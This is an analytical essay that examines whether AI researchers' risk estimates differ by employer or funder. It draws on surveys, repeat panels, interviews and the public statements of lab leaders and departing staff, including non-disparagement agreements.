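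Portfolio reports these results for the sample as a whole, not by employer. It also relays the survey team's caution that frontier labs have been publishing less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names, so their staff are probably underrepresented. This would affect any comparison by employer, because a company researcher in the survey is increasingly likely to work for a firm that still publishes freely, and those firms are not at the centre of the argument about money.

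Suppose that 10 of every 100 industry respondents work at frontier labs and the other 90 have a median answer of 5%. If all ten lab employees answered 50%, the industry median would rise only to about the 56th percentile of the other 90 answers, which might still be 5%. It would move about as little if all ten answered zero. Academics and industry respondents could therefore have similar medians even if frontier-lab staff were far more or far less worried than academics.

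*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 specialists in AI risk, also had few participants from frontier AI companies. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, nine worked at these companies and 102 at universities. With only nine people, one changed answer moves any of that group's percentages by 11 points.

Interviews partly fill the gap. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and called that absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found people through its own contacts,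 that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams were over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some people inside the labs are very worried, but not how common that is.

### People who work on AI safety

Much larger gaps appear when a survey treats safety researchers as a separate group. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, most of them academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several of the statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Six of the nine show how much the gap depends on the subject:

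| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
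| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers differed widely from the other respondents on whether people exaggerate the risks, whether an off switch would work and how soon AGI might arrive. They differed little on whether advanced AIs would try to preserve themselves, which is one of the best-known arguments for worrying. Academics and industry researchers differed by no more than about 0.4 on any of the nine statements, which agrees with the AI Impacts result. The industry group was the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. This counts against the idea that company pay makes researchers hostile to safety, but only weakly, because the group was small.

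Few people in the survey worked in industry, and fewer still in safety. The averages for safety researchers are all exact sevenths (1.57 is eleven divided by seven), so they appear to come from seven people. The industry averages are likewise consistent with fourteen people. If one of the seven safety researchers had strongly agreed that the risks are overstated instead of strongly disagreeing, the group's average would have been 2.14. That would still be more than a point below the academics' average, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

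Field's sampling is a bigger problem. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, ERA:AI, which Field was affiliated with. People who join a safety fellowship are likely to care about AI risk already, so self-selection alone could explain their answers.

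Respondents to Field's survey also chose the label that best described what they were working on, regardless of who paid for it, so lab employees and grant recipients could both have chosen "AI safety researcher". The gap is therefore between people working on different subjects, and it corresponds only loosely to differences in funding.

Knowledge of the arguments also varied by employer. Among academics, 70% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name, compared with 63% of all respondents. The term means the prediction that advanced AIs with many different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents tended to know least about such ideas, and Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. But the correlation could also arise because people who find the subject unpersuasive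 have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

In an earlier survey, from 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donor-funded nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI and received 44 replies. On one question, the five respondents from MIRI averaged about 80%, while those from OpenAI, a frontier lab, averaged about 21%. Both groups worked on long-term AI risk, so the subject of their research can't explain the difference.

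The gap of nearly 60 points is by far the largest in any of these surveys, but it is not a reliable measure of how views vary with donor funding. Five people at one institute are not a sample of donor-funded researchers, and because MIRI's outlook was well known, self-selection and funder selection were probably both strong there. Bensinger also asked about a broader outcome than extinction, the chance that failures connected with AI would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. That can happen without anyone dying, so an answer of 80% is not an 80% estimate of extinction risk and can't be compared with the 5% from AI Impacts.

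The most recent figures for people in AI safety come from February 2026, when 59 people due to attend a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. On a similarly worded AI Impacts question, the 2024 sample of AI researchers had a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%.

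But the 59 were there because they had chosen to work on preventing catastrophe. The leaders also answered more than a year after the AI researchers, and AI improved a great deal in between, which may explain some of the difference. They gave a probability for catastrophe before 2100, while the general AI Impacts question had no end date. The deadline should, if anything, have lowered the leaders' numbers, since a catastrophe before 2100 can't be likelier than one at any time.

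Each of these surveys recruited its worried respondents through a fellowship, professional circle or meeting that attracts people worried about AI. The results leave little doubt that people in AI safety give higher estimates than most AI researchers. However, nobody has yet surveyed a random sample of safety grant recipients, so the 15-point gap between the medians of 25% and 10% is a rough estimate that could easily be wrong by half.

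### Trust in companies

University and company experts disagree about AI companies, although academics and industry researchers gave identical medians for extinction. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked AI experts in the United States how much confidence they had that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or none, compared with 39% of experts at companies.

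Company experts were partly judging their own employers and colleagues, and most people think better of their own workplace than outsiders do. Self-selection, inside knowledge and fear of losing pay could each also have widened the difference.

The pattern fits the possibility, raised earlier, that a job doesn't change an employee's risk estimate but does change her trust in her employer. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two results come from different surveys, and AI Impacts' respondents came from around the world while Pew's lived in one country. A single survey that asked the same people both questions would be much better evidence. Experts on both sides also had little confidence in companies. Two in five company experts doubted that companies would behave responsibly, so a salary from the industry evidently doesn't prevent people from expressing such doubts to a pollster.

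People may divide differently again over policy. When Field asked when humanity should build AGI, safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while industry respondents' answers were more spread out. The 2024 AI Impacts survey asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, and according to Portfolio, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% unchanged. Half the respondents in that survey put the chance of a catastrophe for humanity at 10% or more, yet the sample as a whole was evenly split between faster and slower progress.

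### How much the wording matters

Small changes in wording can shift people's answers by as much as the gaps between employers. Grace and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people different versions of the extinction question. In 2023, the version about extinction caused by future AI advances had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The version about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Taken literally, these results are inconsistent, because extinction caused by loss of control over AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI and so can't be more likely. Presumably, describing how the catastrophe might happen makes it easier to imagine.

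Answers also depend on the question's format. When the researchers had to divide 100% among five outcomes, the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, little more than half the mean from the direct question. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events as examples. AI experts' estimates may vary less than college graduates' do. Even so, a researcher who answers 5% may mean little more than that the outcome is unlikely but possible.

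Researchers who don't ask for a probability can get results that only appear to contradict those of AI Impacts. A team at University College London, led by Cian O'Donovan, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. As Portfolio points out, a person can think an extreme danger far from negligible and still worry more about everyday problems. Similarly, in 2024, 83% of AI Impacts' own respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

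Researchers can give a high estimate of AI risk and still be optimistic overall. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A critic and a defender of AI could therefore each quote the survey accurately and give the impression that researchers agree with them.

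Question wording distorts a comparison between employers less within a single survey, because both groups answered the same questions. If the phrasing doubled everyone's estimate, academics and industry researchers would still have equal medians. Wording seriously distorts comparisons between different surveys, and most of the dramatic contrasts between "AI safety people" and "ordinary researchers" come from such comparisons.

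### Who answers a survey about the end of the world

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't reply, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace addressed this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Respondents received $50, which they could direct to charity, so people with no special interest in the subject also had a reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so it is unlikely that many unconcerned people quit when extinction came up.

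Grace concedes that AI safety researchers were probably more likely than others to respond, but thinks there were too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject also had a median of 5%. Hardly any of them can have responded out of fear of AI, so the headline median doesn't depend on worried respondents. It is less clear how informative their 5% is, because people who have barely considered a question can still give a number, and a small round one is the natural choice.

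Some people refuse for the opposite reason, as Dietterich did. Grace says such people might be around 10% of non-respondents, based on a tiny informal poll, though she doubts the figure is so high. At 10%, they would number about 1,570 of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses, or 8.5%. If all of them would have answered zero, which is the most extreme case, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the median for everyone would be the answer at about the 45th percentile among respondents. According to AI Impacts, that answer was still 5%.

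So deliberate refusals alone would not overturn the result. But the calculation depends heavily on its second assumption, and nobody can check what the thousands of researchers who didn't respond think. Where AI Impacts could compare respondents with non-respondents, it found some differences. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so a fuller sample of them would have raised the survey's estimate of that risk.

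A comparison between employers depends mostly on whether the bias is the same in each group. If worried people are twice as likely as unworried people to reply, at both universities and companies, both groups will look too worried, but the gap between them may be about right. If unworried academics answer out of politeness while unworried company researchers delete the email, the company group will look more worried than it is, and a real gap could disappear. Neither the overall response rate nor the 95% who finished would reveal this.

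Grace also argues that her survey is better than most. She compares it with the University College London study, which had about 53% more respondents but a 4% response rate, and which excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She is judging a competitor, but the response rates are on record and hers is much higher. It still isn't high, and it fell to 10% in the 2024 round.

### The objection to AI Impacts' funding

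AI Impacts has the kind of conflict of interest that its survey might help to investigate. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded the 2023 survey, as Grace and colleagues disclose in their paper. Readers can reasonably start with the suspicion, reported by Scientific American, that the donors' views had influenced the questions.

Grace replied that she would have little to gain from pleasing funders, because money for this sort of work has been easy to find. She added that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, to persuade people with no interest in the subject to take part. She wrote that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to put it back. The team had also registered its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. Dietterich had complained that the questions assume the existential-risk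 perspective, but Grace notes that half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey had mentioned extinction.

This is a good answer to the charge that the team rigged the survey, but a weaker one to the charge that the team and its donors share assumptions, since a team that shares its donors' assumptions can please them without adjusting any results. Easy funding may even be a sign that the donors chose the team because its questions already suited them.

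The conflict of interest matters more for the headline number than for the comparison between employers. A questionnaire that nudged people towards alarm would have nudged academics and industry researchers alike, and a donor who wanted to raise the alarm would have no obvious reason to want the two groups to have the same median. Donors could have had a large effect by choosing what to measure. Open Philanthropy paid for a survey that asked thousands of researchers for a probability of human extinction, which gave newspapers a number to print. The University College London team asked researchers to name their own concerns, and the corresponding figure was 3%.

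## Surveys that asked the same people more than once

No published survey appears to have tracked AI researchers' risk estimates as the researchers changed employers or funders, although a little-noticed one may exist. A few studies have asked the same people the same questions twice, but none appears to separate those who changed jobs in between from those who stayed. They therefore can't show whether pay changes anyone's views, but they do give some idea of how much answers change for other reasons.

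People's answers change between surveys because they read the news, hear new arguments, and respond to hard questions differently on different days. *Ordinary drift* is the change that would have happened without a new employer or funder, and any change after a job move has to be compared with it.

### The 2016 respondents, three years later

Katja Grace's first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all of them again in 2019 and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's new forecasts to their 2016 ones. To their knowledge, nobody had previously gone back to the respondents of an AI forecasting survey.

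The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the group's combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2062. In 2019, the date was 2076. With only 49 people, this 14-year shift could easily be chance, and it was not statistically significant in the team's main tests.

The delay also seems to have come from only one way of asking the question. The team gave 22 of the 49 respondents a date and asked for a probability. Their median estimate of the chance that such machines would exist within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The other 27 were given a probability and asked for a date. Their median forecast for a 50% chance was 47 years away in 2016 (2063) and 40 years away in 2019 (2059), so the date hardly moved. A researcher who had joined a lab between the two surveys might have seemed to change her mind or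 not, depending on which version she received.

AI Impacts warns that Zhang's team reworded many questions, so much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with the 2016 or 2022 surveys. This is less of a problem for the 49 people surveyed in both 2016 and 2019, because the team gave them the 2016 definition of the technology.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the question about five possible outcomes for humanity, which is closer to a risk estimate. They scored each person's answer from +2 (certain to be extremely good) to −2 (certain to be extremely bad). Among the 68 people who answered on both dates, the average score was 0.48 in 2016 and changed by less than 0.01.

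Individual scores changed much more than the average did. The margin of error that Zhang and colleagues report implies that the individual changes had a standard deviation of about three quarters of a point. If they followed a bell curve, about a third of the 68 people moved by more than that, some up and some down. A person could move that far by shifting 25 percentage points from "extremely good" to "on balance bad". Some of this movement probably came from careless answers rather than changes of mind, but a study of job changes would contain careless answers too.

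The score is a crude measure of fear of extinction. Someone who raised her estimate of an extremely bad outcome from 5% to 10%, and took the extra 5 percentage points from "neutral", would lower her score by only 0.1. If all 68 people had done this, the average would have fallen by about one standard error, which the team could not have distinguished from chance. The unchanged average therefore doesn't show that the group's risk estimates stayed the same.

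The results also cannot show whether changing jobs affected people's answers. The team has data on the 2016 respondents' gender, citations, the year they began a doctorate and where they took their first degree, but not on their employer. It did record whether the respondents newly recruited in 2019 worked in academia. Working in academia did not predict when they expected human-level machines, but they answered only once.

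### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A larger panel, known as LEAP, began in June 2025 and surveys its members roughly every month. Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

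In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the expert groups. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant at the usual threshold, when chance alone would produce about 20. People in industry seem to have much the same picture of AI's future as economists and policy specialists. But the questions were about how fast AI would improve and how widely people would use it, so the result doesn't show that the groups agree about the danger. It is also weak evidence about lab employees in particular, because only 20 of the 76 industry members came from the five leading companies.

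In spring 2026, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its first wave, asking how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Answers used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, about nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

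Again, individual answers changed more than the averages did. Over the same nine months of news, 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one point, the distance between electricity and agriculture, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point. The other 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that LEAP's repeated questions may help to distinguish genuine changes of view from noise. This requires at least three answers from the same person. If a member answers 8, then 9.5, she may have changed her mind or been in an odd mood the second time. A third answer would suggest a change of mind if it were near 9.5 and a passing mood if it were near 8.

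LEAP has two limitations as evidence on whether funding influences researchers' views. First, Silver's scale measures the size of AI's effect, not whether the effect is good. A member who expects extinction and a member who expects an end to disease could both answer 10, and a member could become far more frightened without changing her answer. Second, the Forecasting Research Institute reports changes in answers for experts as a whole, without separating people in industry from the others. After the launch, the organisers said that later waves would include some questions about risk. Those answers would be more useful if they also recorded when a member changed employer.

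Open Philanthropy helped fund both LEAP and the 2019 survey. A funder's influence on the wording matters less in a panel than in a single survey, because even if a question is leading, asking the same people twice still shows whether their views have changed.

### Changes of mind after hearing an argument

Two other studies measured how people respond to the case for worrying about AI. Neither was about pay, so they give some idea of how much argument alone can change a view.

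In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates argued that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates then discussed with each researcher whether these arguments held up. University and industry researchers were about equally sympathetic to the arguments.

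Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Researchers who had said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect.

About half of those who replied believed that one conversation had affected their views for months. But Gates asked only for a yes or no, so a yes could mean anything from a new career to a slightly better opinion of one argument. A researcher who found the case weaker than she expected could also say yes. Some may have said yes out of politeness, because Gates had interviewed them. There was also no comparison group of researchers who were not interviewed, some of whom would have changed their minds in those months anyway.

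The second study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), collected probabilities, but only before and after a single evening. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of advanced AI. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers.

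The question came from the AI Impacts survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. The audience's average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Most of the audience, 54 of the 89, chose the same range both times.

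The starting figure shows strong self-selection, although these people chose a talk and not an employer. AI researchers had averaged 16.2% on the original question in 2023. The audience was about 34 points above that before Soares began to speak and about 41 points above it afterward. Someone who surveyed the audience only afterward might have credited him with most of the gap. The comparison is rough, because the audience's question added an assumption and used seven ranges, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Even so, the audience was far more worried than AI researchers before the talk, and the talk accounts for only a small part of the gap.

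How far people moved depended on how much they already knew. One person, who had heard nothing of the subject, is missing from this table:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | Up 12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | Up 10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | Up 3 points |
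| Self-described expert | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | Down 4 points |

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a talk about extinction may have felt pressure to give a higher number, although the poll was anonymous. Soares also gave the talk himself and was one of the two people reporting its effect. Nobody polled the audience again later, so the increase may have faded by the end of the week.

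### Judging a change after a job move

These studies suggest how large ordinary drift can be. If 40 LEAP members had changed employer during the nine months between the two surveys, and their new jobs had no effect on their views, they would probably have changed their answers at about the same rate as the rest of the panel. About six would have raised their answer by more than a point, and four or five would have lowered it by more than a point. A critic who looked only at the six could plausibly but wrongly attribute their changes to their new salaries.

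Averages over many job-changers would be more reliable, but only with the right comparison group. Suppose the 40 were experts who had joined labs, and their average answer rose by 0.30. That is 0.10 more than the rise among LEAP's experts (0.20) and 0.23 more than the rise among the public, but 0.09 less than the rise among the superforecasters (0.39). Lab work could therefore appear to raise or lower answers, depending on the comparison group. The fairest comparison would be with similar experts who stayed in their jobs.

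They would also need to answer in the same months. In the 2019 survey, the average view of AI's effect on humanity was the same as three years earlier. Over nine months, LEAP's experts raised their estimate of the size of AI's effect. The questions were different, but the contrast is a reason not to apply one period's rate of drift to another.

The Harvard results suggest also matching people on prior familiarity with the subject. A machine-learning engineer who has barely thought about extinction might raise her estimate by 12 points after an hour of argument. If she then joined a safety nonprofit, discussions with colleagues could raise it further, even if her salary had no influence. A researcher who had worked on AI risk for years would probably have heard most of the arguments already. If his estimate changed a lot soon after he moved from a nonprofit to a lab, hearing the standard arguments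 for the first time would be a less likely explanation. The change might still come from something he learned inside the lab.

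## Public statements of people who changed employer

Some people have argued publicly about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, under several employers, and their essays and interviews have dates. These records are a poor substitute for a panel survey because not everyone was asked the same question. But the dates can sometimes rule out an explanation, since a salary that began in 2021 can't have caused an opinion voiced in 2013.

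### What lab leaders said before they had companies

Alexander defends the executives by saying they gave "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". His fullest example is Dario Amodei. In October 2013 Amodei, who then had no job in technology, debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and others who took the danger seriously. The transcript is 62 pages long. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity linked to effective altruism, that he worked mainly on safety and feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021.

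Between those two conversations, while at Google, Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, and he and his co-authors wrote that such accidents can be discussed without invoking extreme scenarios. The paper shows that he cared about safety while Google was paying him, but not what he thought about extinction.

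Sam Altman's record fits the argument better. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Emails that emerged in a later lawsuit show that he proposed an AI lab to Elon Musk that May, and he and his co-founders announced OpenAI in December. Because the gap is so short, a determined sceptic could suppose that he already had the company in mind in February.

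Shane Legg's much-quoted interview of June 2011 can't serve as a statement from before he joined an AI company, because he had co-founded DeepMind the year before. Asked about the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he called AI his number one risk for the century. DeepMind was then a tiny start-up with nothing to sell, so a sales motive is unlikely. His doctoral thesis of 2008 predates the company, and it ends with a warning that people should prepare for superintelligent machines if they want to avert disaster.

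David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar case to Canada's Parliament, arguing that concerns about AI risk go back decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (transcript on openparliament.ca). He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product.

The dates refute the claim that company money created the worry, at least for Amodei and probably for Altman. They also suggest that self-selection applies to founders as well as employees, which would explain why so many lab leaders are worried. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, on Katja Grace's blog, points out that a person who expects AI to transform the world is more likely than others to start an AI company.

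But the dates can't show whether money later softened a leader's judgement of his own company. Amodei had no view of Anthropic in 2013 because the company did not yet exist. A leader can worry about AI risk for years and still overrate the safety of his own company once he has a financial stake in it.

People's policy preferences are easier to check because they write them down. In 2017 Amodei hoped that the organisations building AI could be persuaded to cooperate on safety. Alexander, citing a New Yorker article, recounts that Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. In September 2026 Amodei, by then running a company that also had to raise money and compete, again called for a slower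 pace and for cooperation between labs. His general position seems to have stayed the same over those nine years, although he became very rich during them.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal law that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to prove that there was an imminent risk and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and renewing it would require proving the whole case again. The draft would also bar states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would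 be enough to obtain an order.

If money had softened Amodei's preferred policy without changing his fear, he might still say that AI could be catastrophic while his company asked for a government power to restrain it that was hard to use. But Anthropic's draft bill would look the same if its lawyers distrusted the government that would hold that power, or if its lobbyists asked for what they thought Congress would pass. There is no draft bill from Amodei in 2013 to compare it with. Funding could also have influenced Wiblin's disapproval, since he works for 80,000 Hours, which has had large grants from Open Philanthropy.

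The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes experts who believe the labs want to set the terms of their own oversight before they sell shares to the public. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Both can be true, since a company may have long wanted regulation and also want it to be mild.

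### Views on both sides of a move

To learn what a new job did to someone's opinion, a reader needs two statements about the same subject, one from each side of the move, and preferably an earlier one from before she was looking for the job. Very few public figures supply this. These three come closest:

| Person | Before the move | After the move, or on making it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | July 2017, OpenAI employee, on whether other organisations would cooperate over safety: "My hope is that we can" | September 2026, chief executive of Anthropic: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Policy |
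| Joe Carlsmith | April 2021, Open Philanthropy: about 5% by 2070; May 2022, same employer: more than 10% | November 2025, on leaving for Anthropic: a "double-digit" probability | Risk estimate |
| Geoffrey Hinton | March 2023, Google, on AI wiping out humanity: "not inconceivable" | After leaving Google in May 2023: "between 10% and 50% chance" | Risk estimate |

Amodei's 2026 remarks come from *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times. They are more urgent than his 2017 remarks, but AI is far more capable than it was then, so someone with no shares might also have become more urgent. If owning part of a lab had pushed him to favour speed, one would expect his remarks to have become less urgent. But a slowdown that bound every lab could also benefit Anthropic by keeping rivals from overtaking it. His remarks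 are therefore consistent with several motives, including sincere concern.

Carlsmith's case is the most useful of the three, mostly because his estimate changed before he moved. He gave the 5% figure in a report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and about a year later, while working for the same employer, he announced that it had at least doubled. If he had joined a lab or a more alarmed nonprofit in between, an observer might well have attributed the change to the new employer, even though it would have happened anyway.

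His 2025 statement is consistent with the 2022 figure, but "double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%. He also wrote it as he was joining Anthropic, before he had held its shares for long. It is good evidence that he didn't need to lower his estimate to take the job, but it doesn't show whether several years of working with colleagues there and holding shares will lower it. A figure from him in 2028 would be better evidence of that.

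Hinton's public statements about AI risk became much stronger in a short time, though his private view may have changed less. While Google employed him, he told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, and declined to go further. After he left, he gave a range that starts at one in ten. The two statements are compatible, since someone who privately believed the risk was 30% could truthfully call the outcome not inconceivable. On leaving, he also explained that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and had recently stopped thinking so. His age (he was 75), his freedom from Google and the new models of that winter could all have contributed to the change. They coincided within a few months, so two quotations can't show how much each contributed.

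For most of the other obvious candidates, there are estimates from before or after the change of employer, but not both. Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known figures, about 70% in 2024 and about 80% in Alexander's account, come from after he left OpenAI. Paul Christiano's "50/50 chance of doom", which Alexander quotes, dates from 2023, two years after Christiano left. "Doom" here includes outcomes that people could survive. In a breakdown he published that April, Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that period at 46%.

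Holden Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk years before he joined Anthropic. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and in 2016 he wrote that he had come to take the dangers of AI much more seriously. A grant can't explain the change, because during those years he was directing other people's money to charities and becoming a safety funder himself. The people around him might explain it, since they included Amodei, who took part with him in the 2013 debate. Karnofsky has written a great deal about risk, but there are no directly comparable estimates from before and after his later move from funder to lab.

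In an unusual move, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil went from Epoch AI, a research group partly funded by Open Philanthropy, to founding Mechanize, a company launched in April 2025 that aims to automate all work. Some people in AI safety saw this as a betrayal. But Barnett had already published an essay against an indefinite pause in AI development in September 2023, while he was still at Epoch. Because he disagreed with much of the safety world before he left, his case, at least, looks like selective exit. It is also a small counterexample to the idea that people with safety funding have to sound alarmed, since safety money was helping to pay him at the time.

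### Leaving a lab in order to speak

When Hinton left Google, a newspaper implied that he had done so to criticise the company. He corrected it the same day, writing that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly. So although he was eminent, presumably financially secure, and approved of his employer, he still felt that his job limited what he could say.

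In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company told former staff it would not enforce the promise or take back their shares.

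In a second dispute, in July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from raising such concerns and published a whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer considered the policy weak because it routed complaints through the company's own legal team, which would also have to defend the company, and because it left employees whom OpenAI could dismiss at will at risk of losing large future payouts.

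These agreements make much of the evidence from before 2024 unreliable. If a researcher left OpenAI in 2022 and has said nothing critical since, the reason may be that she admired the company or that she signed an agreement. Someone who signed in 2022 and began to criticise OpenAI in the summer of 2024 may have held the same views all along. Anyone willing to refuse and risk $2 million in order to speak probably had strong views, so the first leavers the public heard from were likely to be more worried than leavers in general.

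Google DeepMind's British staff have a similar complaint. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a contract clause that bars them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. On 30 October 2026 an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google has dropped the lifetime term for new recruits, but existing contracts haven't changed. British law voids such a clause where it would prevent a whistleblower's protected disclosure. One employee told the Washington Post that if Google couldn't enforce the ban, its purpose must be to "basically intimidate people". Wilkins (2026) also reports this remark in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

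Under a ban on criticising the company, a Google employee could still say that AI may kill everyone, but she could hardly say that Google is being reckless. Clauses like this should therefore distort what people say about their employers more than they distort public risk estimates. Two DeepMind researchers, Neel Nanda and Mary Phuong, have talked about extinction on camera while working there.

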